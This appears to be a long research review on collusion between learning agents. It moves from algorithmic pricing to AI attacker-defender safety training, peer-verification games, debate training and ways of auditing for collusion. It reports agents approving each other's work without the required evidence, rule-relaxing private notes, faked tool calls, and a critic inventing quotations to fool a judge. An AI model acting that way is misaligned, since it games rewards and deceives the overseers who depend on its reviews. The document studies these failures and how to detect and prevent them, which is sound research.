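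Prices returned reliably after a forced cut because, in 914 pairs of sellers, all 225 states eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices. Those sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two real punishment strategies by hand, and both worked, which shows that the table was large enough to hold one. The learned strategies did badly against an opponent that punished price cuts. When a grim-trigger seller started at a high price, 77 percent of the trained sellers undercut it within four rounds and permanently lost its cooperation.

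The forced cut therefore shows that a brief deviation is unprofitable, but not that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. A fuller test would also force a price rise, use unfamiliar opponents, and calculate the best response to the partner's frozen strategy.

### High prices without memory or punishment

Sellers can also keep prices high because they have misjudged what undercutting would earn. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling and describe how it happens even to algorithms that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish a rival for undercutting.

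The two-price game shows the mechanism. These are the profits that den Boer and colleagues calculated for it, with the first seller's profit listed first:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge high** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge low** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

A seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges. Suppose both sellers have been charging the high price and estimate its value at about 0.34. One tries the low price, earns 0.37, and switches. The other soon switches too, because the high price now earns it only 0.118. With both charging the low price, each earns 0.223 and lowers its estimate of that price's value. But neither has tried the high price much since switching, so their estimates of its value are out of date and still fairly high. Both therefore return to the high price, and the cycle repeats.

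The error persists because the algorithm updates only its estimate for the price it just charged. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the error disappears if the algorithm revises its estimates for all prices at the same speed. It also disappears if each seller learns what its other prices would have earned against the rival's actual price. The low price earns more in every such comparison, whether the rival charged 1.93 or 1.47. This explains why Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, as den Boer and colleagues note, found competitive prices when their algorithms updated all prices at once.

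Exploration matters for a similar reason. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity and concluded that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough.

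However, sellers may not choose to explore that much. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) analyzes a game in which two players first choose how much their Q-learning algorithms will explore and then collect the long-run profits. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would under competition. In the simulations, the players tend to choose more exploration than would maximize their joint profit, but not enough to restore competition.

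Whether these outcomes count as collusion depends on the definition. Many economists require a system of rewards and punishments, while others count any high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design, because buyers pay the same either way. A designer's remedy depends on the cause, because erasing the sellers' memory would remove a punishment strategy but would not stop spontaneous coupling.

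### Is the learning too slow to matter?

The sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle with exploration and learning settings in the middle of their range, which is about 97 years at one price change an hour. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this slowness is built into the method. While a rival chooses most of its prices at random, it can't reliably reward or punish anyone, so collusive equilibria don't exist yet. In their two-price game, the most common collusive strategy became an equilibrium only after random exploration fell below 29 percent, in round 12,308. Making exploration fade a hundred times faster reduced the share of pairs that learned a collusive strategy from 46 percent to 1 percent.

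One reply is that firms could train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by matching trained algorithms with new partners and letting them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Most of the coordination had been specific to the old pair, but some of what the algorithms had learned carried over to new partners.

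Faster algorithms can also learn to collude. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a method that trains neural networks and can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. Some pairs of algorithms reached high prices supported by retaliation within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly changes. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests, and most of those cuts remained unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five rounds.

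These results are weaker than the speed suggests. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, below the 40 percent that Frick gives as the benchmark for uniform pricing. After only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, the share of unprofitable price cuts had been higher, at 41 percent. A firm gains little by cutting a price that is already near the competitive level, so an unprofitable cut is not by itself a sign of punishment.

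Evidence from real markets gives this concern some support. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in German petrol retailing rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Frick puts the increase at almost a third and says it took a couple of years to develop. The data do not show which algorithms the stations used or whether retaliation kept prices high.

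Another objection is that the simulated sellers have too much in common. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that both use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) likewise argues that collusion requires designers to coordinate the algorithms' parameters. The shared setup makes the simulations less realistic as models of rival firms, but it matters less for safety training, where one developer normally chooses the settings for both roles.

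### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices without training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The model's weights never changed, so any adaptation came from the market history and the agents' notes.

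Both versions of the instructions told the agent to maximize long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions produced prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. The first led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Knowledge of how demand works didn't explain the difference, because agents with the first version also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more.

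Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' plans helped explain their prices. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both experiments also erased the agent's insights, so the erasure can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

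This is good evidence that the plans influenced prices, but it leaves much of the price level unexplained. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. The agents also responded only modestly to each other. A rival's price that was 10 cents lower predicted a price about 1 cent lower in the next round with the first version of the instructions, and about 0.2 cents lower with the second. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but their estimates come from ordinary play without any forced price cuts, so they don't show whether undercutting would have been profitable.

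In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, so the high prices are not limited to an old model.

### What carries over to attacker-defender training

None of these experiments involved safety training, so applying their results to attackers and defenders is an inference from how the two kinds of training work. In most of the attacker-defender systems, a game is a single prompt and response, and each role's reward depends only on that exchange. Neither role sees what its opponent did in earlier games. In the pricing model's terms, both roles have no memory and a discount factor of zero, so punishment cannot sustain cooperation as it does between pricing algorithms.

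Earlier games do affect later ones through changes to the weights. If the defender stops skimming, for example, later updates may make the attacker more aggressive. But the algorithm doesn't subtract the defender's future losses from the reward for today's careful response, so the defender has no incentive to preserve a comfortable arrangement.

A developer could supply the missing conditions by changing the design:

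| Condition | Usual attacker-defender game | Change that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The same roles meet repeatedly | One exchange per episode | Many rounds in each episode |
| Each role can react to the past | No access to earlier games | A transcript or notes that persist between rounds |
| Later rewards affect present choices | Reward for the current exchange only | Credit for rewards in later rounds or episodes |

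Collusion between the roles would require all three, along with a joint gain from colluding. In the invented attacker-defender game with the one-point bonus, colluding earns 1 per round, defecting earns 2 once, and competing afterwards earns 0, so the threshold for δ is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or one-half. If the roles value all rounds equally and each episode continues with a fixed probability after every round, that probability serves as δ. Episodes averaging two rounds could therefore sustain collusion in principle.

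A fixed number of rounds would remove this equilibrium if both roles knew which round was last. Neither could be punished after the final round, so both would defect in it. Defecting in the round before would then lose them no future cooperation, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Learning algorithms may not reason backward in this way, so a fixed number of rounds is not a dependable safeguard.

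Some systems already have part of this structure. GPT-Red's test drafts give the attacker a short history to learn from, but the defender gains nothing by defending weakly against these drafts, because only the final attack counts toward the defender's reward. Scoring every exchange and letting the defender see the history would bring the design closer to a repeated game.

Adding memory alone might matter more for language models than for Q-learning sellers. GPT-4 had never trained in the simulated market, yet its agents responded to plans about avoiding price wars. An attacker or defender that could read old transcripts might likewise bring habits of reciprocity from earlier training. If rewards still covered only the current round, further training should weaken those habits whenever defecting earned more reward, as long as the model sometimes tried defecting.

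That last condition matters even in games without memory. Frick also tried proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method often used to train language models. Sellers trained with it reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices unconditionally, without punishing price cuts. Two safety roles that gain jointly from a bad arrangement could likewise stay in it because neither has found the alternative that would earn it more reward.

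Some safety training methods partly protect against this. AdvGame compares two responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares several. This is similar to telling a seller what its other prices would have earned against the same rival. The comparison can correct a mistaken habit only if the better response is among those sampled, so it can't help a defender that always skims weak attacks.

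## Peer verification: agents that approve each other's work unchecked

Sellers that keep prices high pass up an immediate gain from undercutting, so economists look for a threat or a mistake that explains why they don't undercut each other. Two agents that review each other's work may approve it without any threat or mistake. If approving earns more reward than rejecting, each agent does best by approving, whatever the other does.

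Peer verification means having AI agents check each other's work, as when one agent reviews code that another has written. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a game for studying how this breaks down. In each of the game's ten episodes, two agents receive separate tasks, such as deciding whether a Python function meets its specification, and the software logs every tool call they make. The agents then exchange messages, and each submits a verdict on the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept the other's work only if it has received the complete, unaltered log.

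In the main version of the game, an agent that follows this rule has to reject every time. Each agent can send five messages of 200 characters, about 1,000 characters in total, while a log usually runs to between 3,000 and 17,000. After the verdicts, both agents learn whether each verdict was right. Each then writes a private note on the result, which stays in its memory with the rest of the history.

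*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 93.6 percent of runs across ten models, both agents at some point accepted each other's work without seeing the logs. More capable models did not reliably do this less often. On a set of ten task sequences, the share of episodes with mutual acceptance ranged from 14 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, had a rate of 82 percent.

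The behavior becomes more common over the course of a run. Luo and colleagues ran ten pairs of Qwen3.6-27B agents for ten episodes, and the number of pairs that accepted each other's work unchecked in each episode was 0, 1, 2, 6, 7, 10, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The model's weights did not change during these runs, so the agents must have learned the behavior from the history in their memory.

### Why accepting pays

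The game scores a verdict by whether it was right about the work, and the score ignores whether the log arrived. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. A verdict that turns out right earns 10 points, so without the log an agent can expect:

accepting: 10p

rejecting: 10(1 − p)

Accepting a peer's work without checking it scores higher on average than rejecting it whenever p, the probability that the work is correct, is above one-half. The Qwen agents solved about 87 percent of their tasks, so accepting without checking earned an average of 8.7 points, compared with 1.3 for rejecting.

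Both agents also receive the points for both verdicts, so their payoffs are identical. The table shows each agent's expected payoff per episode when p is 0.87.

| | Other agent accepts | Other agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
| **Agent rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

The designer's rule requires the bottom right cell, which gives both agents their lowest payoff. If both move to the top left cell, each gains 14.8 points. Unlike the sellers, neither agent then has an incentive to leave, because switching back to rejection alone would lose it 7.4 points. Mutual acceptance is the only equilibrium of a single episode, so the agents don't need the threat of punishment that can sustain cooperation in repeated games.

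A control in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) supports this explanation. In a shorter version of the game, 15 pairs from each of three models played ten episodes without rewards or feedback on their verdicts, and no pair ever accepted jointly. The control removed both rewards and feedback, so it can't separate their effects.

Agents usually wrote a private note relaxing the rule against accepting work without a raw log before they first broke it. After several rejections, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted in the next episode. In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before their first acceptance without a log. Agents that had been rejecting then accepted in 63.8 percent of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. The notes may partly record a change of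 mind that had already happened. In Cahyono's tests, deleting all the private notes after the habit had formed made little difference, and pairs still accepted jointly in 66 to 100 percent of episodes, depending on the model.

### How large a penalty would have to be

An obvious repair is to keep scoring verdicts by their outcome but add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Without the log, an agent can expect:

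accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

rejecting: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting is at least as good when (1 − p)(1 + λ) ≥ 3p − 1. Subtracting 1 − p from both sides leaves (1 − p)λ ≥ 4p − 2, so the penalty has to satisfy:

λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

| Share of work that is correct (p) | Smallest penalty that deters blind acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The required penalty grows without bound as p approaches 1, because it applies only to faulty work. As the agents improve, faulty work becomes rarer, so each penalty has to outweigh the rewards from a longer run of blind approvals. A penalty that was large enough at the start of training might therefore be too small by the end. A very large one would make training noisy, since a few failures would dominate the rewards.

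A penalty for breaking the rule avoids this problem. If an agent loses a fixed amount c each time it accepts work without the log, whatever the quality of the work, rejecting is better when c is greater than 4p − 2. This threshold is 1.48 for p = 0.87 and never more than 2, so the designer can choose a large enough penalty without knowing p. On the game's ten-point scale, the equivalent limit is 10 points. The designer still needs a way to check whether the log arrived.

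Cahyono tried a 10-point penalty of this kind on pairs that were already approving each other's work unchecked, and it mostly failed. The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change, as a percentage of episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
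| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unexplained penalty may have failed because the test lasted only four episodes, too few for many agents to see any evidence that rejecting was now better. When the other agent's work is correct, accepting earns 10 points and loses 10, while rejecting earns nothing, so both verdicts net zero. Rejecting scores higher only when the work is faulty, which would be about one episode in eight at p = 0.87. An agent trained over thousands of episodes could learn the difference, but one learning from its own short history may not.

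The explanation doesn't cover the pairs that kept accepting work unchecked after acceptance stopped earning rewards. These agents still had rewarded acceptances in memory. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped doing this as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Correcting a payoff may therefore have little effect on agents that remember episodes from before the correction.

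### Is "collusion" the right word?

Both agents score well while defeating the purpose of having them check each other. This is collusion if the term requires no intent or agreement. Economists who reserve the term for schemes of reward and punishment would not use it here, because accepting the other's work is already each agent's best choice.

The habit of accepting a partner's work without checking the log depends little on who the partner is. When Cahyono stopped the rewards and replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one, the newcomer never accepted work without checking the log. The remaining agent still did so in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. The partner had some influence, since the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had done this more often with their old partners. When the rewards continued, most newcomers learned to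 accept unchecked work too. Mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs.

Some pairs explicitly agreed to approve each other's work unchecked. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", and explained that the full logs would not fit. Such agreements started the habit in five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs, but in none of the GPT-6-Luna pairs, so the habit can start without one.

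Other tests suggest that the agents were not protecting each other. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, they never falsely said yes in 60 answers, even though a truthful no lost the partner 10 points. They also accepted only two of 27 pieces of faulty work when the partner had admitted that the work might be wrong. Cahyono thinks the agents adapted reasonably to an impossible rule when they started approving work unchecked, and that the real problem is that they kept doing it.

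The game's design is partly to blame for unchecked approval. A rejection can mean that the work is wrong or that the evidence is missing, but it is scored only as a claim that the work is wrong. An agent that correctly reports missing evidence is therefore told its verdict is wrong about seven times in eight. Letting the agents send complete logs removed this conflict. Cahyono did this with pairs that had been approving each other's work unchecked, then planted faulty work on one side. The reviewers accepted it in two of 135 cases.

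### Rewarding the evidence

Designers can't always repair the channel, so Luo and colleagues trained the agents to follow the rule while the game's misleading feedback continued. Their method, PROVE, uses a separate training reward that depends on whether the complete log arrived:

| | Verdict right about the work | Verdict wrong about the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Log arrived** | 1 | −1 |
| **No log, agent rejects** | 0 | 0 |
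| **No log, agent accepts** | −1 | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting for every value of p. Always rejecting is still not the best policy, because it forgoes the point for correctly accepting verified work. A program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and testing whether at least 99 percent of them appear word for word in the messages.

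The reward still depends on outcomes once the log has arrived. An agent that accepted every delivered log unread would average a reward of p − (1 − p), or 0.74 when p is 0.87, compared with 1 for a perfect reviewer. The difference, 2(1 − p), shrinks towards zero as the agents improve. PROVE therefore removes the incentive to accept without a log, but leaves only a weak incentive to read one.

The other part of the method decides which reward trains which call to the model. A ten-episode run contains hundreds of calls but only 20 verdicts. Suppose training gave each run a single total, and three of four runs contained one unsupported acceptance while the fourth contained two. The first three would score above average, so training would reinforce everything in them, including the unsupported acceptances. PROVE instead compares each call with the corresponding call in other runs of the same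 tasks, using the result that the call most directly affects:

| Call | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The verdict's own reward |
| Message | The average reward of both agents' verdicts |
| Private note | The reward of the agent's next verdict |
| Work on the agent's own task | 1 if the answer is correct, −1 if not |

The last row protects the agent's ability to do its own job, since the same weights do the work and review it. Without that row, task success fell from 85.8 to 80.8 percent after four training updates. The full method reached 86.7 percent at the same point, and mutual acceptance occurred in 8.3 percent of episodes, compared with 25.0 percent.

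### What the training changed

Luo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes, some of which let the agents send complete logs. They then tested the adapter on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | After PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| *Logs too long to send* | | |
| Episodes in which both agents accept | 65.0 | 1.0 |
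| Verdicts that accept | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| *Logs can be sent* | | |
| Acceptance once the complete log has arrived | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Verdicts that accept correct work with the log | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 47.5 | 33.0 |
| *Both settings* | | |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |

Mutual acceptance almost disappeared, including in the four episodes beyond the length of the training runs. The difference in task success is well within the margin of error. The second group of rows is the control for blanket rejection. The trained agents accepted verified work as often as before, so they had not merely learned to reject.

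When the complete log could have been sent, they also still accepted without it 35.0 percent of the time. Much of this comes from the strict check. In 36.4 percent of those cases the complete log had arrived with different formatting, and in another 27.3 percent at least nine-tenths of it had arrived. Under a looser check that compares only letters and digits, the rate fell to 21.0 percent.

The evidence that PROVE makes agents better at finding faults is weaker. Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work rejected rose from 25.0 to 70.4 percent, but these figures combine the two settings. When logs were too long to send, the trained agents rejected nearly everything, so they accepted faulty work in only 1 of 200 verdicts, down from 21. When logs could be sent, the published percentages imply that the number fell only from 18 to 15 in 200. Most of the improvement therefore came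 from agents rejecting nearly everything when logs could not be sent, as expected from the incentives.

Pairing a trained agent with an untrained one tests whether the trained agents behaved well only because their partners did. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, close to the 5.5 percent when paired with another trained agent. Its untrained partner did so in 69.0 percent, almost as often as when paired with another untrained agent. The untrained partner's rate is further evidence that an agent doesn't need a willing partner to approve work unchecked.

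The trained agents still responded to feedback. They received more than three times as many messages calling a rejection wrong as the original model did, because they rejected more. After such a message, the trained model wrote a note relaxing the rule in 32 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the original model. The trained model followed a relaxing note with an unsupported acceptance 9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the original.

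The trained behavior carried over to a reworded rule and to message limits of 100 and 400 characters, with mutual acceptance at or below 1.7 percent in every case. But all these tests used one base model and one game, so it is unclear whether an agent trained this way would follow a different verification rule. The method also needs evidence that a program can check, such as a record that the reviewer ran the tests before approving code. A persuasive safety argument would not qualify. Even a check by a program fails if the agents can forge the evidence. Luo and colleagues note that agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. They suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

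### Debate: paying the reviewer to object

When no program can check the evidence, a designer can give the two roles opposed payoffs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so an agent that approves its opponent's flawed argument lets the opponent win.

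Agents with opposed payoffs also have no joint gain from approving each other's work, so Irving and colleagues point out that memory of earlier debates should not change optimal play. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty but warned that the agents could then collude on consistent lies, since the designer has no independent definition of honesty. Their debate proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments.

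*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to play both roles on difficult mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, and Bob writes a critique. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice receives the share of votes in her favor, r, and Bob receives 1 − r, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length. If a comment from Bob raises Alice's votes from five to eight, he therefore loses three-eighths of a point.

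Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. The payoff therefore overrode the instruction, as it did for the agents in the peer-verification game. Kenton and colleagues observed this change by reading transcripts and don't report how often Bob conceded.

Training with a critic also produced better solutions. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for a model trained on the judge's votes without a critic and 77.3 percent for one trained on the correct answers. The critic was more useful later in training, when it kept accuracy steady. Without it, accuracy fell as the model learned to fool the judge.

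But a reviewer that never approves is also unreliable, and opposed payoffs replaced Bob's incentive to approve with an incentive to mislead the judge. About three-quarters of Alice's solutions were correct by the end, so an honest Bob would have conceded most of the time, but he learned to complain about skipped steps and ambiguous wording. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long objections. With limits of 50 to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them.

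Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that cooperation can work better. They prompted pairs of models, without training them, to look for errors in other models' answers. When told to compete, the models exaggerated and fabricated evidence. When told to reach a consensus, they repeated each other's points, and a stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one. When told to supply evidence that the other had missed, they gave the judge the best basis for a decision, and only this arrangement beat, on average, the stronger model working alone.

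Chen and colleagues' theoretical ranking is less convincing than their experiment. They judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium, in which the statements carry no information, and the cooperative versions by their best. Competition can also have informative equilibria, as they acknowledge, and cooperation can have bad ones. The experiment doesn't settle what training would do, because it prompted the agents to give useful evidence but didn't reward them for it. If a designer trained both agents to raise the judge's confidence, the agents would again share a payoff they could earn without being right.

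## Auditing for collusion: payoffs, regret and probes

A designer can find many shared payoffs before training starts by adding up what each role would earn from every kind of outcome. Later checks cover how the roles behave with new partners, what they achieve, and what happens inside the models.

### Adding up the payoffs

A hypothetical training run uses harmful seeds and two judges. The attacker earns 1 point if a harm judge labels the defender's response harmful and loses 0.5 if its own prompt is unfaithful to the seed. The defender earns 1 if a safety judge passes the response, plus up to 0.5 for detail. Both roles earn 0.3 if the exchange is short.

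| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attack, safe response | 0 | 1.2 |
| Disguised attack, harmful response that both judges catch | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disguised attack, harmful response that only the harm judge catches | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plain request, one-line refusal | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Unfaithful attack, safe response | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The designer wants disguised attacks and safe responses, but two other outcomes give both roles more reward. In the first, the defender writes harmful responses that only the harm judge catches. This outcome is stable because neither role can earn more by switching alone. In the second, the attacker makes plain requests and the defender gives one-line refusals. This becomes attractive to the attacker later in training. A disguised attack that succeeds with probability p earns the attacker p on average, so a plain request earns more once p falls below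 0.3. A length bonus that was harmless early in training can therefore lead the attacker to stop disguising its requests just as the defender becomes strong.

Both problems are simple to fix. If one judge's label sets both rewards, a harmful response that the judge misses earns the attacker nothing. If only the defender receives the length bonus, the attacker has no reason to send plain requests. However, the table covers only the outcomes that the designer thought to list.

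*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal definition of collusion by Foxabbott and colleagues that also compares payoffs. A set of strategies is weakly collusive if it raises every colluder's payoff and lowers every victim's, compared with some baseline. It is strongly collusive if the baseline and the new strategies are also both Nash equilibria. Rose and colleagues object that language models may not have consistent preferences, and that what matters is harm as the operator defines it. The first objection is weak for the two trained roles, since the designer wrote their rewards. The second matters more because the designer is the victim here and has no payoff in the table, so an audit also needs a measure of harm that neither role's reward depends on.

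### Training a new opponent

Exploitability is how much a freshly trained opponent can gain against a role that has stopped learning. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version called NashConv, which adds up the gains available to both players:

NashConv = (best attacker's payoff against this defender − current attacker's payoff) + (best defender's payoff against this attacker − current defender's payoff)

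Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) made reducing exploitability the goal of an early attacker-defender game for language models.

Nobody can search every possible attacker, so in practice the auditor freezes the defender and trains a new attacker against it. Freezing the defender turns the game into an ordinary learning problem with a fixed environment. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. New opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps. This result is a lower bound on how exploitable that version is, because a better learner might have found more weaknesses.

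Recent tests show that capable language models can be easy to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a game called Trust-and-Split. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests models on matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. An opponent fitted to each model's choices earned between 15.9 and 56.2 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomizer, the gain was at most 13.7 percent. Half of the replies were used to choose the opponent's moves, and the other half to measure its payoff. An auditor should likewise test a new attacker on seeds it didn't train on.

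Low exploitability doesn't rule out collusion. In the invented run, the harmful responses that only one judge catches form a Nash equilibrium, so NashConv is zero there. In a related case from *Learning Robust Social Strategies*, a new learner couldn't exploit an agent with a tit-for-tat-style policy and learned to cooperate because cooperation earned the highest reward. An auditor looking for collusion should therefore reward the new attacker only for harm that an independent judge confirms, and leave out the original shaping terms.

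The auditor also needs a comparison with a defender that never trained. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a defender that learned from pairs of better and worse responses. By rounds 8 to 12, it favored the better response more strongly than the original model did on every pair checked. Yet late in training, 57 to 65 percent of attacks on it still succeeded, compared with 51 to 67 percent of attacks on a frozen defender in a parallel run. The perfect score on training pairs was therefore very little evidence of safety. Each defender update was short, so longer training might have helped, and the experiment used only one random seed.

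### Changing partners

Cross-play is cheaper because it needs no new training. Lanctot and colleagues trained several pairs of agents under identical conditions except for the random seed, then matched each first player with every second player. They measured the loss from changing partners as:

loss = (average reward with training partner − average reward with new partners) / average reward with training partner

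The reward is the two agents' combined score. Agents score by hitting each other with beams of light in laser tag and by collecting apples in the gathering game.

| Game | With training partner | With new partners | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

Lanctot and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which each agent had adapted to the habits of one partner. Gathering apples doesn't require coordination, which probably explains why new partners made almost no difference. Training against a mixture of opponents reduced the laser-tag losses to between 5.5 and 15.0 percent.

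An auditor needs to change the formula before using it on attackers and defenders. If their rewards always sum to zero, the combined score is always zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. The auditor should instead compare, for each role separately, the reward it earns with its training partner and the reward it earns with unfamiliar partners. If both roles earn more with their training partner, they may have an arrangement that benefits both. If only the defender earns more, it has probably just learned to counter the attacks its partner uses most.

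A model's success rate against its training partner is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on the partner's strength. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, the hidden minority in a game of deception, and won 89 percent of games against other models but only 37 percent against itself. An attacker that rarely beats its partner may be strong but facing a strong defender. This is why the tournament between ABS and Self-RedTeam needed the original model as a common opponent.

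Cross-play can also miss a habit that every run shares. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write programs to play cooperative games. The researchers told the models to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, but the models could test the programs only against copies of themselves. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with their own partners and 196 with partners from other runs. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 and 36.

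Compatibility was the goal in that experiment, and programs written by different model families were compatible too. In an audit, compatibility could hide a problem. Attackers and defenders from separate runs could reach the same bad arrangement because they share a base model, a judge or a payoff, and cross-play between those runs would then find no loss. Human-written attacks, or attackers trained on a different reward, are a better test.

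### Regret against the best team result

Another approach starts from the result and asks how much worse it is than the best one available. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, do this for teams of language-model agents that are supposed to pursue a shared goal. The agents exchange messages and then each chooses an action. Let F be the team's score, x\* the best joint choice, x_S the choices of a suspected coalition S, and x_rest a fixed set of choices for everyone else. Then:

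regret = F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_rest)

A coalition is Δ-collusive if its regret is at least Δ, for some Δ above zero.

In a small invented example, three agents each claim one of four software tickets. A second claim on the same ticket earns nothing. The team's score is the sum of these points:

| | Urgent fix | Tests | Documentation | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
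| Agent C | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best plan gives A the tests, B the documentation and C the urgent fix, for a total of 19. Suppose A and B agree privately to take the fix and the tests, and then tell C that the documentation is already taken. C takes triage instead, and the total is 7 + 6 + 2 = 15, so the regret is 4.

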